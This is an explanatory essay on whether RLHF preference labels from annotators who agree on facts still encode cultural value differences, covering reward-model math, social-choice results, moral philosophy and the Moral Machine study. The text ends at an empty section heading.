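# Whether preference labels that agree on facts still carry cultural value differences

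## What a preference label records about facts and values

A preference label records that a person, called the annotator, preferred one of two or more AI responses to the same prompt. AI developers collect hundreds of thousands of these labels and use them to fit a reward model, which scores any response. They then train chatbots to produce responses that score well. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

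Developers use preference labels for qualities that they cannot write down as a rule. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) contrasts the question of who is president of the United States, which has a right answer, with a choice between two short poems about an optimistic goldfish. Contested moral questions are more like the choice between poems, at least in that no reference work settles them. If annotators from different cultures choose differently on such questions, their labels may carry a moral disagreement into AI systems. The labels may also differ for reasons unrelated to morality, such as one group's preference for longer answers.

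### Collecting a label

The introduction to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a user writes to a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss". One response offers comfort through faith ("May the love and support of your faith bring you strength"), while the other is secular and reminds the user that healing takes time. Neither response is less accurate than the other. If an annotator picked one, the dataset would contain the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response, but not the reason for the choice.

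Projects collect preference labels in different ways. Annotators for Community Alignment, the five-country dataset that Zhang and colleagues later collected, chose one response out of four. They were instructed to go only by their own opinion and to disregard what the company or other people might value. Other projects show two responses and ask how strongly the annotator prefers one of them, on a five-point or eight-point scale. The eight-point scale has no midpoint, so annotators can't record a tie. According to Lambert, developers who used the eight-point scale still reduced the answers to a binary signal before training. An annotator who found the faith response slightly better and one who found the secular response offensive therefore produce the same training label.

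*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists instructions, cultural context, time pressure and possible ambiguity among the influences on an annotator's judgement. An annotator may also reward a confident answer that is wrong. As Lambert points out, "chosen" means only that the annotator preferred a response to the alternatives shown, not that it is correct. Those alternatives may all have been correct, or all wrong.

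### Fitting a reward model

A typical reward model is a language model that developers have converted to output a single number. Write $r(x, y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The Bradley–Terry model, a rule for paired comparisons that dates from 1952, links scores to choices:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The left-hand side is the probability that an annotator prefers A to B. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any difference in scores into a number between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half, while a lead of 1 for A gives about 73 per cent and a lead of 2 about 88 per cent. Adding ten to every score changes no prediction because the differences stay the same, so a score has meaning only relative to other scores.

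Fitting the model means adjusting its parameters until the recorded choices are as probable as possible. For each label, with $y_c$ the chosen and $y_r$ the rejected response, the training procedure tries to reduce the loss

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

which is large when the rejected response has the higher score and close to zero when the chosen one leads by a wide margin. Suppose that 100 annotators compare the two responses to the grieving user and 60 of them choose the secular one. A sufficiently flexible reward model, fitted to those labels, settles on a secular lead of $\ln(60/40)$, or about 0.41, because that lead reproduces the 60 per cent.

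Developers have often dismissed disagreement between annotators as annotation error. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues that it can reflect real differences in values, and that binary comparisons fail to capture these differences fully, even in datasets that keep each annotator's labels separate.

The formula includes the prompt and the responses but not the annotator. Culture, faith and anything else that influenced the choice are hidden context, which affects the label but is not given to the reward model. A pooled reward model is fitted to the labels of all groups together, so it gives one response the same lead over the other for every group. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cautions that this is not a neutral "human preference". A group-conditioned reward model can give different scores for different groups, or for different inferred types of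 annotator.

### From scores to behaviour

The simplest use of the scores is best-of-N sampling. A chatbot writes N responses, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the top one. The chatbot itself stays as it was. In rejection sampling, developers go a step further and train the chatbot on the high scorers. Reinforcement learning proper adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring responses become more probable, with a penalty for straying too far from the starting point:

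$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the chatbot in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the chatbot before training. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much their response probabilities differ, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for that difference.

This step can turn a modest majority among annotators into near-uniform chatbot behaviour. At the exact optimum of the objective, training multiplies the odds of the secular response against the faith response by $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$, where $\Delta r$ is the secular lead. With a lead of 0.41 and $\beta$ at 0.1, the factor is about 58. A chatbot that initially gave the two responses equally often would then give the secular one about 98 per cent of the time. It would reproduce the annotators' 60–40 split only at $\beta = 1$.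 Real training may not reach the optimum, so this calculation is not a forecast, but it shows why small differences in labels deserve attention.

According to Lambert, the training recipe for early chatbots centred on a single reward model. Later recipes add reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and some methods skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on preference labels. Preference data still helps shape chatbots' general behaviour, but for the latest models it is unknown how much of it comes from people and how much from AI judges. Lambert also reports that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Outside researchers therefore rely largely on datasets built for study.

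### Three meanings of agreeing on facts

The phrase "labels that agree on facts" is ambiguous, and evidence about one reading of it does not carry over to the others.

On one reading, preference labels agree on facts when the two responses being compared are equally accurate. Two such responses to the same prompt are a fact-matched pair, and annotators cannot choose between them on accuracy. The faith response and the secular response are fact-matched if the faith response only expresses a wish. If it asserted that the dead person is now in heaven, annotators would disagree about its accuracy, and the pair would be fact-matched for only some of them.

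Annotators may hold different factual beliefs even when the responses they compare are equally accurate. For example, one annotator might think that prayer eases grief and that most users who write about their grief are religious, while another believes neither. Both could care only about comforting the user and still choose different responses. Their labels would then look as if the annotators had different values, meaning different views of what is good, right or more important. To rule this out, a researcher has to tell the annotators the relevant facts or measure what they believe.

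Some preference labels record only whether an answer is correct. In mathematics, developers can build preference data automatically by marking a correct solution as chosen and an incorrect one as rejected. These labels should agree across cultures, but their agreement is not evidence of shared values, because the choice depends only on correctness.

Some of these readings have more evidence on cultural differences than others. Moral choice experiments describe the same situation to every participant, so they come closest to ensuring that participants share the same factual beliefs, although people can read their own assumptions into a story. Comparisons of equally accurate responses hold accuracy constant but don't control for what annotators believe. General preference datasets can include pairs of every kind.

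### Moral judgement, taste, custom and expectation

Even when the facts are not in dispute, an annotator can choose the secular response for reasons that have little to do with morality. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* that a preference shows which of a limited set of responses the annotator favoured, but not which values lie behind the choice. It can also reflect a mix of agreement on values, factuality, helpfulness and fluency.

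An annotator may prefer the secular response because they think one ought not to bring religion uninvited to a grieving stranger, which is a moral judgement. They may also prefer it for its style, because it was shorter or warmer. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes values, defined as moral and cultural beliefs, from style, defined as verbosity, reading difficulty, confidence and warmth. The researchers generated responses with opposite stances, then rewrote each one in 16 combinations of those style traits so that stance and style could vary separately. When annotators choose between ordinary chatbot responses, stance and style are not separated in this way.

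Knowledge of local customs can also determine which response an annotator prefers. An annotator who knows that condolences in her town always mention God may reject the secular response as clumsy, much as she would reject a wrong form of address. She is judging how competently the response is written, and an atheist who knew the custom could make the same judgement.

An annotator may also report what the community expects. For example, a secular person may choose the faith response because the neighbours would want it. The instructions therefore matter a great deal. Zhang and colleagues asked only for personal opinion, whereas Yao and colleagues asked participants to judge, from the perspective of their own cultural community, which questions involved values important to it. The same person could honestly give different answers under the two instructions.

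In reinforcement learning, a "value" is a numerical estimate of future reward, and Lambert notes that papers on RLHF do not always distinguish this from the ethical sense. Even in the ethical sense, people can differ in their values without disagreeing morally. Someone may rank faith above self-reliance in times of grief without thinking the secular response is morally wrong. If the two user groups in the grief example choose as Zhang and colleagues imagine, they differ in their values, but whether they disagree morally depends on their reasons.

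### Measuring values, and the trouble with countries

One of the two frameworks that recur in this research is the Inglehart–Welzel dimensions, named after the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel. These are two axes drawn from the World Values Survey, a long-running questionnaire study of values around the world. The first runs from traditional values (religion, family ties, deference to authority, national pride) to secular-rational values, which give these less weight. The second runs from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values such as tolerance, environmental protection and a say in public decisions. The grief example lies on the first axis. Ghate and colleagues used ten survey items to place about 94,000 respondents on both axes. They classed 41 per cent as traditional and survival-oriented, 29 per cent as secular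 and self-expressive, and the rest in the two mixed groups.

The Schwartz values are ten basic values proposed by the social psychologist Shalom Schwartz: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. A standard questionnaire measures how much weight a person gives to each. Most people endorse most of them to some degree, so the interesting differences are in how people prioritize them. For example, two people may both highly value benevolence towards the bereaved but disagree about how much tradition should count.

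Researchers often sort annotators by country, which is easy to record and a rough guide to culture. Besides nationality, Yao and colleagues screened participants on ethnicity, country and length of residence, primary language, family background and self-reported identity. They sampled across regions in China and ethnic groups in Singapore because one country can contain several communities with different values. Recruitment requirements also limit whom the labels represent. Zhang and colleagues had to require some English from all their annotators, so their Brazilian labels come from Brazilians who can read English instructions and work on a labelling platform. On everyday prompts, they found that the Inglehart–Welzel dimensions did not explain variation between their five countries, although people within each country differed widely.

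### Three claims to keep apart

The claim that values differ across cultures is about people, so surveys or moral choice experiments can support it without chatbot ratings.

Two groups may agree on the facts and differ in values without their preference labels recording the difference. This happens when the responses on offer don't differ on the values in dispute. If both responses to a grieving user are secular, for example, a devout annotator and an atheist can choose between them only on style. This is a problem of candidate coverage, the extent to which the responses on offer span the values on which people differ. Labels may also differ between groups with the same values, because of taste, custom or different beliefs about the user, and this can be mistaken for a difference in values.

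The last claim is that a reward model learns the difference from the labels. A clear split between groups in the labels is not enough to show this, because the fitted model may average it away. Finding that the model leans towards secular answers is not enough either, because a reward model is usually built from a language model already trained on text containing opinions, so the lean may predate the first label.

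## What comparisons can and cannot identify in principle

If two sets of values would produce the same preference labels, no number of labels can show which set the annotators hold. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable when unlimited data of a given kind would determine it. Some value differences between cultures are identifiable from comparisons and others are not, and researchers can often work out which are identifiable before recruiting annotators.

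### What a fact-matched pair removes

Suppose that annotators belong to groups, and write $g$ for one of the groups. A simple model of their choices takes the Bradley–Terry formula and splits the difference between two scores into values, accuracy and style:

$$P_g(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\beta_g\big[\,w_g\cdot\Delta V + a_g\,\Delta F + s_g\cdot\Delta S\,\big]\Big)$$

Here $\Delta V$ lists how much further response A goes than response B on each value at stake, such as the affirmation of faith, and $w_g$ lists the weight that the group gives to each of those values. $\Delta F$ is the difference in factual accuracy and $\Delta S$ lists the differences in style, with weights $a_g$ and $s_g$. The factor $\beta_g$ measures how consistently members of the group follow their weights. Near zero they choose almost at random, and at high values they nearly always pick the response that the weights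 favour. (It has no connection with the penalty $\beta$ in the training objective.)

In a fact-matched pair $\Delta F$ is zero, so the accuracy term vanishes. The style term stays.

Matching responses on facts also leaves differences in factual belief in place. If group $g$ overrates A's accuracy relative to B's by $e_g$, the term $a_g e_g$ remains in the formula.

The factor $\beta_g$ causes a subtler problem. It multiplies every weight, so the labels depend only on the products of $\beta_g$ and the weights. If a group's weights give the faith response a lead of 1.39 and $\beta_g$ is 1, its members choose that response 80 per cent of the time. If $\beta_g$ is half that, perhaps because the annotators are tired or are reading in a second language, the share drops to 67 per cent. A group with half the attachment to faith and no extra noise would also choose it 67 per cent of the time. Asking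 the same people the same question again would measure the 67 per cent more precisely but would not show which explanation is right.

Noise of this kind pulls a group's share towards 50 per cent but never across it. It could therefore explain why one group chooses the faith response 80 per cent of the time and another only 60, but not why one group favours the faith response and another the secular one. Ratios of weights within a group can also still be identified, because $\beta_g$ cancels. To compare the strength of values between groups, researchers would have to calibrate $\beta_g$ on a feature that they assume both groups care about equally, such as correct spelling, and the labels can't justify that assumption.

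### Pooling two groups

Suppose a devout group and a mostly secular group of equal size compare the two responses to the grieving user. The devout group chooses the faith response 80 per cent of the time and the secular group 30 per cent. A group-conditioned reward model, fitted to each group's labels, gives the faith response a lead of $\ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39$ for the devout group and $\ln(0.3/0.7) = -0.85$ for the secular group. A reward model fitted to the pooled labels, 55 per cent of which favour the faith response, gives it a lead of $\ln(0.55/0.45)$, or about 0.20, which is a mild preference that neither group has.

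A system that maximises the pooled score gives everyone the faith response, which matches 55 per cent of the choices in the data. Giving the devout group the faith response and the other group the secular one would match 75 per cent.

In this example the pooled score has the same sign as the average of the two groups' leads, which is 0.27, but with other proportions the signs can differ. Suppose a devout third of annotators choose the faith response 98 per cent of the time, and the other two thirds choose it 25 per cent of the time. The pooled share is 49.3 per cent, so the secular response gets the higher score. But the devout third has a lead of 3.89 and the others a lead of −1.10, so the average across all annotators is 0.56 in favour of faith.

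In another population, every annotator could be nearly indifferent and choose the faith response 49.3 per cent of the time. Single anonymous labels from the two populations would look the same, so no algorithm could tell the populations apart, even though the average strength of preference points in opposite directions. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved an impossibility of this kind for annotators who always choose what they prefer. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, extended it to any continuous model of choice, including Bradley–Terry, whenever there are at least two types of annotator. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) states that, in RLHF with more than one annotator, no algorithm can recover the mean reward for every possible population, even from infinite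 data.

It is debatable whether a reward model should aim for the average strength of preference. Shirali and colleagues argue that it is the natural target for a single policy, but add that the choice is social and not purely technical. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example in its favour. A college-admissions chatbot learns from mostly high-income students, who would rather not read about a grant for poor students, so it stops mentioning the grant to the minority who badly need it. They also warn that a system that follows the most intense preferences could be dangerous. The average also has the calibration problem, since a group that answers more consistently appears to care more and so gets more weight.

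### The Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to pooled labels with hidden context ranks three or more responses by their Borda count, a voting rule that adds up how often each candidate beats each of the others. The theorem assumes unlimited labels, pairs drawn uniformly at random and a reward model flexible enough to give any response any score.

Training adjusts each response's score until the number of comparisons it is expected to win under the model equals the number it won. A response with a higher score has a higher expected number of wins, so ranking responses by score gives the same order as ranking them by wins.

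Suppose the grieving user could receive one of three responses. Response A offers comfort through faith, response B asks whether faith is a source of support, and response C is wholly secular. Sixty per cent of annotators rank them A, B, C, and 40 per cent rank them B, C, A. The table shows the share of annotators who prefer each row's response to each column's.

| | over A | over B | over C | Borda count |
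|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (faith) | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B (asks about faith) | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| C (secular) | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

B wins even though 60 per cent of annotators prefer A to B. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the preference shares for A, B and C gives scores of about 1.24 for A, 1.55 for B and 0 for C, and predicts that only 42 per cent prefer A to B. If the developers had never offered C, A would have won by 60 per cent to 40.

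B is defensible as a good compromise because nobody ranks it last, but the outcome depends on C, which nobody ranks first. Shirali and colleagues use a version of the count that weights each opponent by how often it appears in the data. Under this weighting, B wins the example only if C makes up more than a fifth of the sampled responses, even though moral attitudes towards A and B are the same on either side of that threshold.

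Shirali and colleagues tested how often this matters with real opinions, using 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys. They estimated how strongly different political groups favoured each answer, then varied how often each answer would appear in comparisons. For 306 questions, about a fifth, some choice of frequencies changed the Borda ranking, and for 136 it changed the winner. In half of the cases where the ranking changed, shifting less than 23 per cent of the sampling probability was enough to change it.

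Noise can also change which response ranks first. In one of their constructed examples, two types of annotator disagree over three responses, and doubling the noise in everyone's choices reverses the order of the top two, even though nobody's underlying preferences change. Their analysis concerns direct preference optimisation, which skips the reward model, but they note that similar conclusions hold for RLHF.

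Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that the order fitted to pooled comparisons matches the order of average utility if individual departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response. Random carelessness might meet these conditions, but cultural differences generally don't, because an annotator who likes the faith response more than average will tend to like the secular one less than average.

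Annotators who understand the rule can also exploit it. If the 60 per cent who favour A pretend to rank C above B, the totals become 1.2 for A, 0.8 for B and 1.0 for C, and A wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues point to this incentive to misreport as a weakness of RLHF. An annotator with a stake in a contested moral question has more reason to misreport than one comparing recipes.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also looked for the effect in real labels, using a dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which some annotators had judged which response was more helpful and others which was less harmful. They trained reward models on each part and on both, then tested them on pairs of replies, one safe and one harmful, the latter written by a chatbot that a user had tricked. The helpfulness model scored the harmful reply higher in 52.4 per cent of cases, the harmlessness model in 3.7 per cent, and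 the pooled model in 25.1 per cent. The hidden context here was the annotators' instructions, not their culture.

### Two axioms that fitted rewards violate

Social choice theory studies voting rules and evaluates them by axioms a reasonable rule should satisfy. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, tested reward learning against two of these axioms. Pareto optimality requires that when every annotator prefers one response to another, the preferred response gets the higher score. Pairwise majority consistency requires the reward model to reproduce a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if such a ranking exists and the model can express it.

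The fitted model violates majority consistency even in the example with three responses. Majorities prefer A to B and A to C, and everyone prefers B to C, so the majority ranking is A, B, C, but the model ranks them B, A, C.

A fully flexible reward model satisfies Pareto optimality because the Borda count does. Ge and colleagues proved that this guarantee no longer holds when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features of the response. In their construction, two camps disagree about three very different responses, each of which has a near-copy. Both camps prefer one of the near-copies to its original, for different reasons. Comparisons between the very different responses determine the fitted weights almost entirely, since two near-identical responses can only differ slightly in score. The weights that fit those comparisons score the original above the near-copy, even though every annotator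 prefers the near-copy.

Typical reward models compute features with a large neural network and take a weighted sum of them in the last step, so the result applies most directly if training does not change the features. Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical. Their proofs assume a complete ranking from every annotator, which no real dataset contains. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) restates both axioms for data in which each annotator compares only some pairs. Ge and colleagues also constructed a rule, based on counting majority victories, that satisfies both axioms even with weighted-sum rewards, so the violations come from the usual way of fitting and a developer could avoid them.

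### Linking labels to people

The simplest remedy for pooling is to record each annotator's group. The devout and secular groups then have separate shares of 80 and 30 per cent, which makes the difference visible. But this doesn't prevent pooling within each group. Zhang and colleagues found that annotators within one country differ widely, so a reward model fitted to one country's labels still pools their preferences, and its scores follow a Borda count of them.

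Collecting several labels from each annotator makes it possible to study differences within a group. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, examined what a split in anonymous labels can represent. An even split might come from identical annotators who choose at random, from two camps with fixed, opposing preferences, or from people who see no difference but have to pick something. Anonymous forced choices cannot distinguish these cases. Allowing ties measures indifference directly, and asking the same annotator twice measures stable disagreement.

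The devout and secular groups show how asking the same question twice helps. Two annotators drawn at random from the combined population disagree 49.5 per cent of the time. One annotator who answers the same question twice, without remembering the first answer, gives different answers 37 per cent of the time on average. The gap of 12.5 percentage points is due to stable differences between people. If everyone chose faith with the same 55 per cent probability, both figures would be 49.5 per cent. Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on simulated data. The method also assumes that repeated answers are independent given the annotator's stable type, so people who remember and repeat their first answer will look more settled than they are.

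How many comparisons each person has to make depends on what the researcher wants to recover. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, study how to rank chatbots by average utility when people can differ in any way. They cite a result by Gölz and colleagues (2025) that one comparison per person can be too few, however many people take part. They prove that the number of repeats needed for each person and task grows in proportion to $\log(1/\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the smallest gap in average utility between any two chatbots. Narrowing the gap from 0.1 to 0.01 roughly doubles the number of repeats needed.

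The proof shows that single labels fail because one label per person identifies only the average probability of choosing A. Two labels per person also identify how widely that probability varies between people, and each further repeat adds a finer detail of the distribution. Average utility depends on all of these details, but less and less on the finer ones, which is why the number of repeats required grows so slowly. One of Aiyer and Shao's methods draws the number of repeats at random for each person, and in simulations it needed an average of only 1 to 2.24.

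This is less demanding than it may sound, but existing data often falls short of it. Aiyer and Shao note that a public site for comparing chatbots had collected 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024, an average of fewer than three each. Their theorem also assumes that $\beta$ is known and the same for everyone. If cultures differ in $\beta_g$, the repeats measure the product of noise and values, as before.

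Recovering the types of annotator, rather than only an average, requires several different comparisons from each person. If there are two hidden types, one comparison involves three unknowns (the share of one type and each type's probability of choosing A), but the labels give only one number. With two comparisons per annotator, there are five unknowns, and the frequencies of the possible answer patterns give three numbers. With three comparisons, there are seven of each. The economics paper *Identifying Behavioral Types* (2026) shows that, under certain conditions and apart from coincidental exceptions, three choice occasions per person are enough to determine both the mix of types and how each type chooses.

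A ranking of three responses gives three pairwise comparisons from the same person. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that pairwise preferences alone cannot identify the distribution of annotator types and that rankings of three or more responses are necessary. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) credits Chidambaram and colleagues with a related argument for richer feedback than binary labels. Annotator types recovered from such feedback are unlabeled, so linking them to cultures still requires information about the annotators.

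Even rich data can be hard to use. Shirali and colleagues found that two labels from the same person allow an approximate correction to standard training. They also considered the ideal case, in which an annotator of every type labels every pair. In that case, one direct training method converges on the policy with the best average reward, but it uses only the pairs on which all types agree. They proved that with more than three types, every direct method with this guarantee must discard the disagreements. On moral questions, those are the labels that matter most. They suggest instead training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the scores, which requires knowing the types.

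### Candidate coverage and shared items

Knowing who gave each label doesn't help identify differences in values unless the candidate responses differ in values. In the formula, the weight $w_g$ multiplies $\Delta V$, so when $\Delta V$ is zero, the labels can't determine the weight, however many there are. Zhang and colleagues found that several responses sampled from a chatbot in the usual way often don't differ in values.

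The contrasts must also differ from one another. A pair that sets faith against secular comfort may change several Schwartz values at once, such as tradition, conformity and benevolence, so its labels show only their combined effect. Separating ten values requires at least ten kinds of contrast, none of which is a combination of the others.

Groups also need to compare some of the same pairs. If Indian annotators mostly compare advice about weddings and American annotators mostly compare advice about careers, a difference in how often they choose the traditional response may come entirely from the prompts. When the pairs are identical, $\Delta V$ and $\Delta S$ are the same for both groups, so differences between the groups' shares must come from weights, beliefs or noise. If translation changes the tone of the responses, $\Delta V$ and $\Delta S$ may no longer match. Zhang and colleagues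 built both kinds of link into Community Alignment. At least ten annotators labelled each of 2,582 sets of a prompt and its responses, and individual annotators took part in many conversations.

### Rankings without reasons

Even if all of these conditions held and researchers knew exactly how each group ranks every response, they would not know why. If every faith response is warmer than its secular counterpart by the same amount, the labels depend only on the sum of the weights on faith and warmth. An annotator who puts a weight of 1 on faith and 0 on warmth would choose between any pair with the same probabilities as one who puts 0 on faith and 1 on warmth.

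Researchers can separate warmth from content by writing warm and cold versions of both responses. Ghate and colleagues use style rewrites for this purpose. Such rewrites can't separate out beliefs about prayer and grief, because those beliefs affect every comparison between the faith response and the secular one, whatever the style. Separating $a_g e_g$ from $w_g \cdot \Delta V$ still requires information about what annotators believe.

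The formula also doesn't show whether a weight reflects a moral judgement or a custom. Repeated labels wouldn't distinguish the two, since customs can be as stable as principles. Saravanan and colleagues similarly don't take their own measure as proof that a lasting disagreement is a meaningful difference in values.

Nobody knows the true weights of real annotators, so researchers can't check directly whether a method has recovered them. Nowak (2026) raises this problem in *AllotNet*, which presents a model meant to learn how people from different cultures would allocate scarce humanitarian aid. He tested the model on a simulated population whose moral types he had fixed in advance. From 104 million simulated responses, it recovered the order of importance of seven ethical criteria perfectly. It sorted the simulated people into their hidden types less well, scoring 0.67 on an index where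 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. Nowak has not yet trained the model on real judgements.

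## Moral choices across cultures when the facts are given

Comparisons alone can't separate what people value from what they believe, so researchers studying values also have to control for beliefs. They usually do this by giving everyone the same facts and then asking for a moral choice. Long before anyone ran such experiments, philosophers argued about how much disagreement would remain, and their examples show why the answer is hard to establish.

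### Disagreement in belief and in attitude

In *Facts and Values* (1963), the American philosopher Charles Stevenson distinguishes disagreement in belief from disagreement in attitude. Two people disagree in belief when they hold beliefs that cannot both be true, as when doctors dispute the cause of an illness. They disagree in attitude when one favours something that the other opposes, or favours less, so that they can't both get what they want. In either case, neither is content to leave the other's view as it is.

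Stevenson's main example is a wage dispute in which a union says that the workers ought to earn more and the company says that they ought not. The two sides may also disagree in belief, about the cost of living or the company's earnings, but Stevenson thought that their disagreement in attitude determines which facts matter and when the argument ends. What the company paid fifty years ago is irrelevant, even if everyone accepts the figure, because it is unlikely to change anyone's attitude to wages now. The union will stop arguing about the cost of living if the company comes to favor the higher wage, but the dispute will go on if both sides accept all the same facts and still want different wages.

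Attitudes often depend on beliefs, so agreement on the facts may bring agreement on values. For example, a child stops wanting to touch a live coal after learning that it burns. But Stevenson thought that we usually can't tell in advance whether agreement on the facts will have this effect, and that two people could in principle share every belief and still disagree in attitude.

That logical possibility doesn't show that cultures actually differ in this way. Stevenson suggested that temperament, social needs and group pressure lead different communities to opposed attitudes more directly than to opposed factual beliefs. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson*, he conceded that different beliefs about the consequences of actions might explain these opposed attitudes equally well.

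Beliefs can also be about attitudes. Two people who disagree about whether most voters will favour a new tax disagree in belief. Similarly, when annotators choose what they think their community would want, their choices may differ only because they hold different beliefs about the community's attitudes.

### The Hopi and the culture of honour

In the 1950s, the philosopher Richard Brandt studied the moral views of the Hopi, a Native American people in Arizona. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021), he found differences in basic moral attitudes between the Hopi and white Americans that he did not think differences in non-moral belief could explain. In his best-known example, Hopi children caught small birds and played with them so roughly that the birds often died. Hopi adults saw little wrong with this. Brandt looked for a belief that would explain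 their attitude, such as that birds feel no pain, but did not find one.

Brandt's evidence for a difference in values is that he found no factual belief to explain the disagreement, so a single belief he overlooked would remove that evidence. He may have overlooked one. Some of the Hopi he interviewed found his questions perplexing and remarked on how hard they were, so their answers may not have revealed everything they believed about animals. The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams published a critique of the study in 1997.

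John Doris and Alexandra Plakias proposed a case from within the United States, drawing on work by the psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett. Certain kinds of violence are more common among white people in the American South than in the North, which Cohen and Nisbett attributed to a Southern "culture of honour" that permits harsh responses even to minor insults. Many early settlers in the South descended from herders, for instance in Scotland. Herders could easily lose their animals to thieves, and a reputation for violent retaliation made theft less likely.

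Cohen and Nisbett (1997), in *Field Experiments Examining the Culture of Honor*, came close to holding the facts constant. They sent employers across the United States letters from a fictitious job applicant who confessed to a past crime. In one version he had killed a man in a conflict over honour, and every employer who received that version read the same account. Southern and western employers responded to it with more understanding than northern ones. When he confessed to a theft instead, the regions responded alike.

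Factual beliefs could still explain the difference. A southern employer might think that a man who lets an insult pass invites worse treatment, which may well have been true among herders. A northern employer might think that a man who has killed over an insult is likely to be violent at work. The two would disagree about danger, even if they weighed danger and honour the same way. Doris and his colleagues thought it unreasonable to attribute the difference to ignorance of non-moral facts, but they called their conclusion tentative.

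In *Moral disagreement and non-moral ignorance* (2019), Smyth argues that philosophers rely too readily on factual explanations, and criticises the popular claim that many false moral beliefs result from ignorance about non-moral matters. The dispute remains open partly because philosophers want to know whether disagreement would persist under ideal conditions, and they haven't agreed what those are. David Brink, for example, counts a lack of systematic reflection as a shortcoming. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is doubtful that Cohen and Nisbett's evidence shows that the regional difference would survive such reflection, and confident estimates of how much disagreement would persist may be premature.

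Annotators don't reflect under ideal conditions, so a disagreement that an hour of careful thought would resolve still enters the preference dataset. It counts as a value difference as long as it doesn't come from different beliefs about the facts. Brink's reply matters a great deal for whether there are objective moral truths, but much less for whether labels differ between cultures.

A moral disagreement might be only apparent in another way, and this one does affect labels. People in one society may accept polygamy while people in another reject it, but each may be judging only what is acceptable in their own society. If conditions in the two societies differ, both judgements might follow from a principle that everyone accepts. Annotators who compare two pieces of advice about marriage, with no country in the prompt, could likewise each be thinking of their own society. To rule this out,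 a researcher has to specify where the scenario takes place as well as what happens in it.

### The Moral Machine

The largest experiment of this kind is *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza, Kim and colleagues, 2018). Visitors to a website had to choose whether a self-driving car with failed brakes should stay on course or swerve. The researchers fixed the outcome of each choice. One set of characters would die if the car stayed on course, and another set would die if it swerved. The site gathered about 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories.

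The dilemmas varied nine attributes. Visitors chose between humans and pets, more and fewer lives, young and old, women and men, fit and unfit people, high and low social status, people crossing legally and illegally, and pedestrians and passengers. They also chose between letting the car continue and making it swerve. The website randomised the dilemmas so that, across many of them, the characters' ages were unrelated to the other features of the crash.

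Randomisation makes it possible to estimate the average effect of one attribute without modelling how people combine all nine. For age, the quantity is

$$\Delta P_{\text{age}} = \mathbb{E}_z\big[\,P(\text{spare} \mid \text{young}, z) - P(\text{spare} \mid \text{old}, z)\,\big]$$

where $z$ stands for everything else in the dilemma and the average runs over all the combinations that the website could show. Statisticians call this the average marginal component effect. Because age was random, researchers can estimate it by subtracting the share of old characters that visitors spared from the share of young ones. The answer was 0.49. In a straight choice between the two, that corresponds to sparing the young about 74.5 per cent of the time and the old 25.5 per cent. The preferences for humans over pets, for more lives over fewer and for the young over the old were the three strongest.

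Awad and colleagues then grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents by how similar their nine effects were. They found three large clusters, which broadly match the groups of countries on the Inglehart–Welzel map. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin American countries and some countries with French influence.

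The clusters differed mainly in how strongly they held shared preferences. The preferences for sparing the young and for sparing high-status characters were both much weaker in the Eastern cluster and much stronger in the Southern one. Southern countries had a much weaker preference for humans over pets. All three clusters had about the same moderate preference for people crossing legally and the same weak preference for pedestrians over passengers. The comparison uses standardised scores, which measure how far a cluster lies above or below the average country, so a large gap in scores may correspond to a modest number of percentage points.

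If Eastern respondents had differed only in answering less carefully, all of their effects should have been smaller. Carelessness alone does not easily explain why their effect for age was smaller while their effect for legal crossing was similar, so the pattern across attributes is better evidence of a cultural difference than any single effect.

The sample is less convincing because visitors found the website themselves, and most of those who gave their details were men in their twenties or thirties who had been to college. The clusters therefore compare online volunteers from different countries, who may be more alike than the countries' populations are, or may differ in other ways.

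### Forced choices

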